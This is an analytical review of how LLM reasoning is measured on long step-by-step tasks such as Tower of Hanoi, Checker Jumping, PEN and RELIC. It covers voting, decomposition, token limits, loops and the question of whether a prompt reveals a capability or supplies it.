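In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Lawsen's objection about output length on Tower of Hanoi. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each call from the position the last one had reached. They tried three to ten disks, with ten runs for each size. Gemini still failed consistently at about eight disks and above.

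The researchers reused the original study's prompts with minor changes, so Gemini had to work out for itself how to continue from the middle of a solution. With the recursive method, it is hard to work out in a new call which smaller puzzles are unfinished from the position alone, whereas the alternating strategy in the 20-disk run needs only the previous move. The researchers also didn't use voting to stop a wrong move from reaching the next call.

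When two copies of Gemini took turns and shared a memory, they did worse, struggling with as few as four disks. In most runs they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to track the position. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, without their reasoning modes, made one move at a time through a tool. The simulator blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each legal one. Success still collapsed at fewer disks than when the same models wrote out the whole solution at once. The models got stuck in loops. With eight disks, when they returned to a position, they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40 per cent of the time.

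One explanation that Su and colleagues consider is that a model can recite a memorised solution in a single response but has to choose each move when it plays step by step. The simulator did little to help it choose. Nearly every position allows three legal moves, and an eight-disk puzzle has 6,561 positions. The prompt also contained the full history of moves, so the models may have been copying their own loops. The researchers conclude that apparent reasoning is largely the repetition of likely patterns, but they ran each setting only once, on one puzzle, which is weak evidence for such a general claim.

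### A vote at every step

In the 20-disk run, the program put the same question to GPT-4.1-mini several times and accepted an answer once it was *k* votes ahead of every other. To see what this does to *p*, suppose that only one wrong answer competes with the right one. Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead has a mirror image in which each vote is reversed and the wrong answer wins. The winning sequence contains *k* more right votes than wrong ones, which makes it (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>*k*</sup> times as likely as its mirror image. Those are the odds of a right decision, so its probability is

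1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

The model's error rate was on the order of one in 1,000 for responses of normal length. The table uses the formula with *p* = 0.999 for all 1,048,575 moves.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong decision | Expected wrong decisions | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | 1,049 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 998,000 | 1.05 | 35% |
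| 3 votes | 1 in 997 million | 0.001 | 99.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead divides the error rate by about 1,000, so a task 1,000 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. A less accurate model needs a larger lead. For a 95 per cent chance of a perfect run, the formula gives a lead of four votes at 99 per cent accuracy and eight at 90 per cent.

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes, and the system made every move correctly. The run differed from the two failed experiments in several ways at once, including the supplied strategy and the voting. With an error rate of one in 1,000, a model would solve eight disks about 77 per cent of the time without any voting. The strategy and the short calls could therefore account for most of the success at eight disks, where Gemini failed. Without voting, the model would have almost no chance of solving 20 disks.

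#### When the same question goes wrong twice

The formula also assumes that errors in repeated answers to the same question are independent. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, GPT-4.1-mini answered each step twice and never got the same step wrong twice. In the full run, however, repeated errors on the same step were more common than expected by chance. Many came from unusually long or badly formatted responses.

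In one such response, the model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 was on top of it. It then found three moves that each seemed to be the "only" legal one, and kept looping until it reached the token limit. Accuracy fell to about 90 per cent for responses longer than about 700 tokens. The program therefore discarded any response that exceeded 750 tokens or had the wrong format, and queried the model again.

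One step still needed 18 votes. The paper prints two of the wrong answers, and in both the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, mistaking disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk. The right answer eventually won the vote, but the run could have failed if the model had been slightly more likely to misread that position.

#### Why the steps have to be small

Voting helps only if several responses give the same right answer, which becomes rare when each response covers many moves. At 99 per cent accuracy per move, a response with ten moves is entirely right 90 per cent of the time. A response with 1,000 moves is entirely right about once in 23,000 attempts, so the program would have to request a huge number of useless responses. This may partly explain why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting on whole answers barely increased the number of steps that models could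 complete.

### Steps that a model usually gets wrong

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé tested the same kind of loop on Checker Jumping, where a puzzle with *n* checkers of each colour takes (*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves. Unlike Shojaee and colleagues, they gave the models a direct strategy. They compared three ways of carrying it out: writing the whole solution in one response, writing as much as the model chose in each call, and making one move per call with no history. One move per call generally worked best, although GPT-5.2 did better on larger puzzles when it could choose how much to write in each call.

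They then added voting with a lead of three, and finally their own method, which looks several moves ahead. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model | Checkers per colour | One move per call | With voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
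| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved nearly every puzzle with 16 checkers per colour but none with 15, which take fewer moves, so the number of moves cannot explain the failures. The models made almost no errors on most steps, but got a few steps wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those steps more frequent. If a model is right 40 per cent of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the right answer wins 23 per cent of votes when the winner needs a lead of three, and less than 2 per cent when it needs a lead of ten.

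In most of the mistakes, the model picked a suitable move but wrote the resulting board incorrectly. On its hardest steps, o4-mini tended to drop a red checker from a long row of identical letters, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. The next call includes only the incorrect board, so the model cannot tell that a checker is missing. Pushkin and Abbé call this the "no-recovery bottleneck".

#### Restoring some context

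Their lookahead method starts with several separate predictions of the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, the program asks for the next eight moves, once from the current position and once from the previous one. It discards any sequence that contradicts the move already made, and the remaining sequences vote on the current move until one candidate is three votes ahead.

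A model can be more likely to get a hard step right if it starts from an earlier one. On its hardest step with 15 checkers, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started at that step, 74 per cent of the time when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two steps earlier. Pushkin and Abbé think that correct steps earlier in a response make later ones more reliable, which is the helpful counterpart of a model repeating its own errors. Combining predictions from different starting points raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 checkers from zero to 76 per cent.

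The method took o4-mini about 7 million tokens per solution with 13 checkers, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone. For GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers, the initial predictions agreed on wrong answers so often that the researchers increased the number of predictions to 70, and a solution then took 43.5 million tokens. Lookahead also doesn't always improve results. With 14 checkers, the reasoning model Qwen3-235B solved every puzzle with voting and 84 per cent with lookahead.

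An easier fix might be to number each checker, so that a missing one would be obvious. Pushkin and Abbé suggest this but did not test it. It resembles the numbering of words that helped GPT-4 with PERM. If it worked, it would show that the trouble with isolated steps is partly due to notation.

### Checks, retries and stored state

A program can also check each answer and ask again when the check fails. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, calculate how reliable this is. Let *ρ* be the highest chance that the check rejects an answer, *R* the number of attempts allowed per step, and *α* the largest share of accepted answers that are wrong. The chance of getting through *N* steps with every stored result correct is at least

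[(1 − *ρ*<sup>*R*</sup>)(1 − *α*)]<sup>*N*</sup>.

Allowing more attempts at each step reduces the risk of running out of them, but it doesn't reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In their example, a task has 100 steps, half the answers fail the check, and the model gets up to 12 attempts at each step. If two in every 10,000 accepted answers are wrong, the guarantee is about 96 per cent. If one in 100 is wrong, the guarantee cannot exceed 37 per cent, however many attempts the program allows. The simulator that Su and colleagues used for Tower of Hanoi had this weakness, because it rejected illegal moves but accepted legal ones that made no progress towards the solution.

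In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested a model that had to carry the state between separate steps. The task was MD5, a standard procedure that scrambles a text into a fixed-length code. Ordinary software did the calculations in 196 calls, and the model, gpt-oss-120b, only had to pass the right numbers from one call to the next. With the better of two hosting services, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code got it right. If every call were equally reliable, that would mean about one mistake in 400 calls. But another 71 runs, some of them abandoned during development, never produced a code, so the success rate among completed runs overstates the model's reliability.

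The researchers then replaced the software with further copies of the model, which did the arithmetic by a majority vote of three. The arithmetic became reliable, and the remaining failures came overwhelmingly from numbers that the main model had carried over wrongly. Storing those numbers in a program would be a natural fix. Runs also failed when the hosting software removed the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. The 20-disk Hanoi system worked even though it discarded that reasoning after every move, probably because each call restated everything the next move depended on. Deleting the history is safe only if the program has stored the information that later steps need.

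### The best split depends on the solver

The designers of these loops choose the steps, and steps that look natural to them may not suit the model. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, studied this in systems that write a short program from examples of its input and output. One model, the decomposer, proposes an intermediate result, and another, the solver, writes code to produce it. The computer then runs the code, updates the state and repeats the loop.

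A proposed intermediate result can be nearly right and still be useless to the solver. For example, the task might be to turn the list 9, 1, 4, 0, 1 into 14, 4. One solution subtracts 2 from every number, keeps the positive results and doubles them, so the reference intermediate result is 7, −1, 2, −2, −1. A decomposer trained to imitate such references proposed 7, 0, 2, 3, −1. Three of the five numbers match, but no single operation in the system's language can produce this list, because it would have to turn the two 1s in the input into different numbers.

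The researchers trained a second decomposer on the same references but also rewarded it when its proposals made the solver, which they kept fixed, more likely to produce the correct code. The table gives the percentage of tasks each system solved. The programs in the longer set were longer than any in the training data.

| Type of task | Imitation | Solver-aware | Imitation, longer programs | Solver-aware, longer programs |
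|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepcoder (lists) | 66.5 | 73.6 | 33.3 | 40.7 |
| Lambdabeam (lists, richer language) | 58.5 | 64.9 | 28.5 | 32.5 |
| Robustfill (text) | 94.1 | 94.1 | 90.8 | 90.8 |

On Deepcoder, the solver-aware decomposer matched the reference result in only 32 per cent of steps, compared with 79 per cent for the imitator. But the solver wrote the right code for 87 per cent of the solver-aware decomposer's proposals, compared with 73 per cent of the imitator's. The solver-aware decomposer brought no gain on Robustfill, where each step has to produce the next piece of the text, starting from the front. This fixes the order of the steps and leaves the decomposer little to adapt.

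When Zenkner and colleagues gave the solver the exact reference steps, it solved 94.7 per cent of the ordinary Deepcoder tasks, far more than with either decomposer, so the reference steps themselves were not bad. The imitator did worse largely because its steps were close to the references but didn't match them. The solver-aware system also solved some tasks that the solver missed with the exact references, about 63 of 2,000 on Deepcoder and 110 of 2,000 on Lambdabeam. This is better evidence that a good split depends on the solver.

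These were small models trained from scratch. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 69 of 200 tasks after solver-aware training and 61 after further imitation, a difference that could be chance in a single training run. But other evidence suggests the same is true of larger models. GPT-5.2 sometimes did better when it chose how many moves to make, and Pushkin and Abbé found that different models had largely different hard steps in Checker Jumping, so a division of the work that suits one model may leave another with the steps it does worst.

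### What the score measures

A score from such a loop measures the model together with the program that divides the work and stores the state. In the 20-disk run, GPT-4.1-mini produced every move and every new position. The program stored the position and the number of moves to request, filtered the responses and counted the votes. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. According to the voting formula, the same model with the same prompt would almost certainly fail, instead of almost certainly succeeding, if the program accepted the model's first answer at each step.

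Accuracy on a single step, before any voting, comes closer to measuring the model's own ability, although it still depends on the strategy and the notation for the position used in the prompt. Meyerson and colleagues also gave the model more of the planning. In a small experiment on multiplication, copies of GPT-4.1-mini proposed ways to divide each problem, voted on the proposals and then solved the parts. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95 per cent of those with two six-digit numbers. The program still controlled when the model was asked for a division, how deep the divisions could go and how the winning proposal was chosen.

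## What do solution time and termination add to accuracy?

Accuracy doesn't measure how long a model worked or how its run ended. Thomm and colleagues recorded both for o1-preview. On the PEN task, the average run took 83 seconds with examples only, 77 with a task description and 41 with a step-by-step decomposition. Dividing the average time by the accuracy gives the time spent per correct answer.

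| Prompt | PEN | PERM |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | undefined (no correct answers) | 860 s |
| Description | 110 s | 90 s |
| Decomposition | 48 s | 52 s |

The figure of 860 seconds is rough, because it would double if the true accuracy were 5 per cent instead of 10.

On PERM, the description cut the time per correct answer by a factor of 9.5. Nearly all of this came from accuracy, which rose by a factor of 7.1, while the time per run fell by a factor of only 1.3. On PEN, the decomposition cut the time per correct answer by a factor of 2.3, mostly because the time per run fell by a factor of 1.9.

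These averages mix successful and failed runs, so a prompt could lower them just by causing fewer failures. On PERM, that could explain the decomposition's whole saving. If correct runs took 38 seconds and failed runs 128 seconds with both prompts, the averages would be

0.71 × 38 + 0.29 × 128 ≈ 64 and 0.90 × 38 + 0.10 × 128 ≈ 47,

which are the reported times. On PEN, the same explanation would require correct runs to take 5 seconds and failed runs 245. Five seconds is implausibly short for a dozen moves that depend on each other, so the decomposition probably did make individual PEN runs faster.

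### Why would a worked solution save time?

The model may have spent less time searching for the rule. The description had already stated the rule and saved only six seconds. But the word "neighbor" was ambiguous until the worked solutions clarified it, so with the description alone the model may still have been testing different readings against the examples.

The model may also have done less checking. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports that worked examples cut the number of times a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 went back over its work on maths problems from 414 per problem to fewer than three, while accuracy rose from 10 to 43 per cent. Much of the checking was evidently useless. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) similarly found that cutting off the last quarter of models' reasoning and asking for an answer saved about 25 per cent of the tokens with almost no loss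 of accuracy.

Alternatively, the model may have copied the format of the worked solution. The PEN solution printed in the paper takes about 300 words to produce a 12-word answer and never checks anything twice, so a model that imitated it would write something equally short. But a model can also check less without a format to copy. On some of the harder maths problems in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, just asking the model to reason step by step reduced reflections more than worked examples did.

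Comparing rows of different lengths would help to separate these explanations. Searching for the rule should take about the same time whatever the row's length, while following the chain and checking it should take longer with every move. Suppose that, with the description, runs with 8 moves took 61 seconds and runs with 16 moves took 93. Each move would then take 4 seconds, and the other 29 seconds would be fixed. The decomposition would reduce the fixed time if it mainly saved searching, and the time per move if it saved checking or gave the model a shorter format.

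Changing the worked solutions would distinguish the last two explanations. If the model copies their format, worked solutions with two lookups per word should make it slower. If specifying "right neighbour" in the description cut the time to about 41 seconds without any worked solutions, the ambiguity would have been the main cause. Thomm and colleagues ran none of these tests.

### Seconds and tokens

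Solution times also vary with how busy the provider's servers are. If the runs with decompositions happened at a quiet hour, they would look faster for reasons unrelated to the prompt. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests models on abstract puzzles, found that its requests consistently timed out when it let models reason for longer, partly because of how its software waited for answers.

The number of reasoning tokens doesn't depend on server load, so it is better than solution time for comparing prompts on one model. Providers can report it even when they hide the reasoning text. It is less useful for comparing different models, because models divide text into tokens differently and a large model does more computation per token than a small one. Solution time is still the measure that matters to a user waiting for an answer.

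*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends recording reasoning tokens and answer tokens separately where possible. A decomposition prompt could lead a model to reason briefly in private and then write out the 300-word solution in its visible answer. Its reasoning tokens would fall, but only because it had moved the work to the answer.

### Runs that reach a limit

Researchers usually limit how long a run can last or how many tokens it can use. If a run reaches the limit, they have what statisticians call a censored measurement: they know only that the run would have needed more time or tokens.

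In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) asked a small Qwen3 model several times for the least odd prime factor of 2019<sup>8</sup> + 1, which is 97. They limited each response to 4,096 tokens. One response gave 97 after 1,478 tokens, another gave 353 after 3,032, and a third was still testing small primes when it reached the limit. The two finished responses average 2,255 tokens. Counting the third as 4,096 raises the average to 2,869, which is still too low by an unknown amount because the third response was cut off.

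Censoring can reverse a comparison between prompts. Suppose half the runs with one prompt take 40 seconds and half take 200, for an average of 120, while every run with a second prompt takes 60. The second prompt halves the average time. But if the researchers stop runs after 100 seconds and discard the unfinished ones, the first prompt averages 40 seconds and looks faster. If they instead record the unfinished runs as 100 seconds, the first prompt averages 70, and the second prompt's advantage shrinks from 60 seconds to 10.

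Discarding unfinished runs also distorts accuracy, because those runs tend to be on harder problems. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) gave a model 512 tokens for each of 1,319 school maths problems. The model got 99.0 per cent right when it finished within the limit and 31.8 per cent when it was cut off, based on whatever answers the researchers could extract.

When ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 at medium effort, the model returned answers for 93 of 100 tasks on one test. ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong, which gave a score of 53 per cent. Leaving them out would have given 57 per cent. At high effort, o3 returned no answer for most tasks, and its earlier answers were more accurate than its later ones, so ARC Prize published no score.

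Jiang and colleagues avoid both problems by estimating, for every token limit, the probabilities that a run has finished correctly, has finished incorrectly, or is still going. They applied this to ten versions of open models on 2,787 maths questions. The weaker models failed mostly by giving wrong answers, while the stronger ones more often failed by running out of tokens. The most accurate model was an exception, as its responses were short and seldom reached the limit. A clearer description might help a model that gives wrong answers, but a model that runs out of tokens might only need a higher limit.

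### Stopping in the wrong place

Termination accuracy measures whether an answer ends where the procedure does, not whether the run finishes. On PEN, 14 per cent of o1-preview's answers ended in the right place when the prompt contained only examples, compared with 86 per cent when it included the description. The increase does not necessarily mean that the description taught the model when to stop, because a model that follows the wrong rule can apply a sensible stopping test to the wrong word.

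One such mistake is to follow the real chain but check whether the neighbour, rather than the current word, has a match. Every move would be correct, but the solver would stop too early. On the small instance whose answer is "xy wv7ql xy5wv", it would stop after "wv7ql", because no word begins with "ql". On the 62-word row that Thomm and colleagues use as their first example, it would stop after four of the answer's 14 words.

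A solver that instead matches the neighbours to each other follows a false chain and stops when that chain runs out. On the 62-word row, the false chain also gives a 14-word answer, so the answer's length would not reveal the mistake. The termination test does reveal it, because the word to the left of the last answer word still has a match.

The 62-word row has 31 neighbours, and two of them count as proper endings, one beside the end of the real chain and one beside the end of the unused chain. A solver that stopped at a random neighbour would pass that test about 6 per cent of the time. Given only examples, o1-preview passed 14 per cent of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

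A wrong stopping rule can also prevent a run from finishing. Of the seven GPT-4 attempts at PEN that began with an endlessly looping program, one still reached the right answer, three ended in wrong answers, and three ran out of tries.

### Runs that never produce an answer

Incomplete runs can make a capable model look incapable. *Same question, different history* (2026) tested two reasoning models at their default settings. GLM-5.1 completed only about 23 per cent of its answers and MiniMax-M2.7 about 80 per cent. Switching off reasoning in both models and raising MiniMax-M2.7's output limit increased completion to about 95 per cent for GLM-5.1 and 99 per cent for MiniMax-M2.7. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises checking how often runs hit the limit before trusting any score.

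The number of tokens a model needs to finish depends on the task. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that a limit of 32,768 tokens cut off fewer than 1 per cent of runs on a standard set of maths problems. On the harder AIME, the same limit cut off between 7 and 11 per cent of runs by the four reasoning models.

Raising the token limit helps only up to a point. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, raising it from 256 to 1,024 corrected 197 of 512 answers and made no correct answers wrong. In another, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 corrected none of 1,319 answers and made one correct answer wrong.

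Some runs also stop too soon. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter model after further training on answers without reasoning. On school maths problems, 79 per cent of its responses ended before it had finished reasoning. None of these had reached the token limit, so a higher limit would not have helped.

#### Loops

A model may also repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 700 problems that tend to cause this, including long division, square roots and Tower of Hanoi. The table gives the percentage of runs that looped when the models reasoned.

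| Model | AIME 2025 | Loop-prone problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.7 | 62.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.7 | 50.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.0 | 30.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.3 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.0 | 4.7 |

Models got stuck in loops that repeated either digits or sentences. Digit loops were common in models without reasoning training too, but sentence loops occurred mainly in reasoning models. Sentence loops tended to begin when a model could not solve the problem but kept generating attempts. The model first restated the same ideas in different words, then repeated the same words. Nearly all the loops in Claude and Gemini were digit loops.

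*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 units of text appears at least 20 times. Among the open models tested on AIME problems, one with 1.5 billion parameters looped on 51 per cent of the hard problems and 13 per cent of the easy ones when it always chose its most likely next token. Across all the problems, it looped 30 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the larger model whose answers it had learned from.

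The paper explains this with a small network of paths. At a junction with five paths forward, the training examples take the correct one 70 per cent of the time and go back to the start 30 per cent of the time. The model cannot tell which path is correct, so it gives each a probability of 0.70 ÷ 5 = 0.14. Going back, at 0.30, is then the most likely single step, so a model that always takes the most likely step goes back every time, although the training examples usually move forward.

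More randomness breaks many of these loops, but the model still can't identify the right path, so its reasoning stays longer than necessary. If the same thing happens on PEN, loops should be most common when the prompt contains only examples, because the model then can't identify which step would make progress. A task description would then help runs finish as well as reach the right answer. This is untested, and o1-preview's average of 83 seconds is little evidence of endless loops.

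#### Questions with missing information

A model can also reason for a long time because the question has no definite answer. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, asked DeepSeek-R1 "What is the value of a?" with no other information. The model reasoned for several minutes and answered 2.

When a necessary number was removed from 582 school maths problems, R1's average response grew from 1,226 tokens to 3,246, and o3-mini's from 384 to 1,516. The sensible response was to point out that something was missing, but R1 did so only 16.5 per cent of the time and o3-mini 23.7 per cent. GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training, did so 46.9 per cent of the time, in about 200 tokens. The reasoning models often identified the gap early but then questioned that conclusion, reread the problem and guessed at what the user had meant.

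An examples-only prompt is slightly different, because eight PEN examples contain enough information for a suitable solver to find the rule. But a model that cannot find the rule may behave similarly, trying one interpretation after another.

### When harder problems get less reasoning

A short run can also be a bad sign. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models a task that requires more work as it gets larger, and found that the models did less work once the task was past a certain size.

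In RELIC, the model has to decide whether a set of rules, called a grammar, can produce a given string of symbols. The solver starts with the symbol S and keeps replacing symbols according to the rules.

In a small example from the paper, one rule turns S into the pair A B. Two more rules split A into C D and B into E F, and the last four replace C, D, E and F with t43, t51, t66 and t72, respectively. The grammar can therefore produce "t43 t51 t66 t72", so the answer for that string is yes. It cannot produce "t51 t43 t66 t72", because no rule allows the first two symbols to change places.

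The 200 grammars in the test are much larger, with up to several hundred rules, and the strings have up to 50 symbols. A symbol can often come from several rules, so the solver has to consider different ways of dividing up the string. In standard methods, the work grows with the number of rules and with the cube of the string's length, so a 50-symbol string takes about 125 times as much work as a 10-symbol one. The prompt gives the grammar and explains the question, but it doesn't specify a method or include solved examples.

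#### Accuracy and effort

Petty and colleagues tested eight models on a task where guessing would be right half the time. They ran the OpenAI models in April and May 2025. The reasoning model o3 did best, at 70 per cent, followed by GPT-4.1 mini at 63 and the reasoning model o4-mini at 59. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano scored 54, and the three small open models just under 50. On the largest grammars, all eight scored close to chance.

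One of the small models, a 7-billion-parameter version of R1, had a limit of only 2,048 tokens, so some of its failures may have been unfinished runs. The OpenAI models had no such limit, so the cutoff cannot explain their results.

The OpenAI models' token use rose with string length at first, but more slowly than the task required. It peaked early, at about a tenth of what the models could have used, and then fell. Reasoning models had shown a similar drop on the Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles, but RELIC adds evidence about what models do when they write less.

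#### From derivations to guesses

Although the three GPT-4.1 models are not reasoning models, they write out working that the researchers could read. On short strings and small grammars, the models often attempted a full derivation. On longer strings, they increasingly wrote that a string was probably valid because it was long, or because its symbols appeared somewhere in the grammar.

Petty and colleagues measured this shift by having GPT-5 classify the responses. Its labels matched those of human readers on 83 per cent of a sample of 62. The share of responses that tried to follow the rules peaked at short lengths and then fell quickly, at about the same point as the number of tokens did.

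The answers themselves also look like guesses. At 50 symbols, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini answered yes for almost every string, while GPT-4.1 answered no for most strings at every length. A model that was checking derivations would not give the same answer so often.

OpenAI hid the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so Petty and colleagues rely on the falling token counts to conclude that these models must also have switched to guessing, which they call "quiet quitting". Guessing is the most likely explanation, because a more efficient method would not have brought accuracy down towards 50 per cent. But in some of the visible responses, models chose a valid method and then made a mistake or strayed from it, so a hidden run could also be short because an early mistake led to a quick, confident answer.

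Petty and colleagues considered whether the models had misunderstood the task. Training two small Gemma models on grammars, strings and correct answers did not significantly improve their performance, which suggests that the difficulty had another cause, at least for models of that size. The researchers suggest that telling models which strategy to use might help, but they did not test this. Trying a prompt that works through the standard method on a small grammar would show whether a decomposition can keep a model from switching to guesses.

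### Efficient work or giving up?

The same model can use few tokens both when it succeeds and when it fails. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) switched off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and asked the model to show its working. On two of the synthetic tasks, 200 words of working were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on inputs of about 100 items. On a third, which involved counting, the model also used few tokens, but its accuracy was poor. It often refused to count step by step or jumped straight to a wrong total.

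When a guess is very unlikely to be right, accuracy is enough to show whether a model that finished sooner worked more efficiently or gave up. A correct PEN answer has a dozen or so words in a particular order. The decomposition nearly halved o1-preview's time on PEN and raised its accuracy to 85 per cent, so the model was working more efficiently.

On a yes-or-no task such as RELIC, a single correct answer is weak evidence that a model solved the problem. In one RELIC response, the small R1 model rejected a string because it did not contain "t27", a symbol that was not in the grammar. The string happened to be invalid, so the answer counted as correct, and the mistake was visible only in the written reasoning.

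Comparing how long correct and failed runs took would also help explain o1-preview's failures with the PEN description. Short failed runs would suggest that the model settled too quickly on a wrong reading of "neighbor", while long ones would suggest that it kept trying different readings or lost track of its position in the chain. Thomm and colleagues report only the average time over all runs.

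## Does a better prompt reveal a capability or supply part of it?

o1-preview failed every PEN instance when the prompt contained only examples, and solved 70 per cent of them once the prompt also described the rule. There are three ways to read this rise. Perhaps the model could already do the task and the description only brought the ability out. Perhaps the description did part of the work, so the higher score belongs to the model and the prompt together. Or perhaps the two prompts tested different abilities, and there was never a single ability to bring out.

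If the model already had the ability, its score of zero was a bad underestimate, and other low scores may be too. If the prompt supplied part of the solution, the score of 70 per cent overstates what the model can do for someone who doesn't know the rule.

### The same weights under every prompt

The argument for a latent ability is that a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the weights must already have made possible whatever o1-preview did with the description. On this view, the examples-only score is a lower bound on how well the model can do, and it may be able to do much better.

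But the argument applies to every prompt, including one that contains the answer. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* gives the example of a prompt that reads "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model correctly outputs 57, but this doesn't show that it can add. Similarly, we could put the right answer above each row of PEN and ask the model to copy it. A model that had scored zero would then score close to 100 per cent with the same weights. Unchanged weights therefore show that the model could already do something, but not that it could already solve PEN.

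A rise in the score is better evidence of a latent ability when the added text would fit any task. Adding "Reason step by step" to the description of PERM considerably raised GPT-4's share of correct matches, although the phrase contains nothing about pointers or counting. The phrase cannot have supplied the procedure, so GPT-4 must have been better at following chains of matches than its earlier answers suggested. The description of PEN, by contrast, contains the rule, which o1-preview is unlikely to have learned in training because the task was new.

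### What the prompt leaves to the model

Neither the description of PEN nor the worked solutions contain the answers to the test rows. The same text comes before every row, but the right answer changes, so the model has to get whatever is specific to an answer from the row itself.

Harding and Sharadin propose a test for whether a model's output comes from doing a given task: the output should change when, and only when, the input changes in a way that matters to the task. In their example, a model answers 57 to an addition problem that includes 23, but it would still answer 57 if the 23 were replaced with 24, so it isn't adding.

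We can apply the test to the small PEN instance:

`ab xy nb3ac xy2wv fq0zz xy5wv ab4fq wv7ql rt8gt ry4up ac3rt wv5ql`

The right answer is "xy wv7ql xy5wv". Changing "ab4fq" to "ab4nb" sends the solver into the chain of unused words, and the right answer becomes "xy wv7ql xy2wv wv5ql ry4up". A solver that wrongly matches the neighbours to each other would give the same answer as before, because the neighbours haven't changed. Changing "ab4fq" to "ab6fq" shouldn't change the answer, because the digit isn't used in the matching and the word isn't in the answer.

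Nobody appears to have published this test for o1-preview, but its success on many different rows is similar evidence. Each new row is a large change that matters to the task, and the model usually gave the new correct answer when the prompt included the description.

The prompt did supply the procedure, though. Thomm and colleagues acknowledge that they devised the algorithm in the worked solutions to PERM themselves and tailored it to a weakness of GPT-4.

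There is no good way to divide a score into a share from the prompt and a share from the model, and the task accuracy on PERM shows why.

| Model | Examples only | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6% | 42% |
| o1-preview | 10% | 90% |

With only examples in the prompt, replacing GPT-4 with a better model adds 4 points. Keeping GPT-4 and improving the prompt adds 36. Making both changes adds 84, and the 44 points beyond the sum of the separate gains depend on having both. On PEN, the whole gain depends on having both, because GPT-4 scored zero with the decomposition and o1-preview scored zero with neither the decomposition nor the description. There is therefore no meaningful way to divide o1-preview's 85 per cent between the model and the prompt.

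### One ability or several?

If all the prompts measured one ability, a model that scored higher than another with one prompt should not score lower with a different prompt. A change in the size of the gap between them would be weak evidence against this. GPT-4 and o1-preview were level on PEN with examples only and 70 points apart with the description, which could happen even with a single ability if the examples-only version was too hard for both.

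Cases where the ranking of models reverses are more telling. GPT-4 made more correct moves on PEN than Gemini-Pro when both alternated between the chain and the neighbours, but fewer when both listed the chain first. In another reversal, OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than its reasoning model o3 at inferring an unusual chess rule from records of play, but much worse than o1, another OpenAI reasoning model, at writing out the steps of a program. This comparison is loose because the reasoning models and experiments differed, but it suggests that rule induction and execution don't always improve together.

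If finding the rule and following it are separate abilities, o1-preview's zero on PEN is a very uninformative lower bound on how well it can follow the rule. But the zero directly measures how well the model finds the rule from eight examples, at least with that wording and layout. The 70 per cent it scored with the description doesn't correct this measurement, because the model no longer had to find the rule.

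The three readings are therefore compatible. Supplying the rule in the description revealed that o1-preview could usually follow it, but not whether the model could have found the rule by itself.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists have long dealt with a similar problem by distinguishing competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what that person does on a given occasion. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), argues that researchers should apply the distinction to machines. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support. Their longer stares show that they do know something about gravity, which their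 poor control of their hands had hidden.

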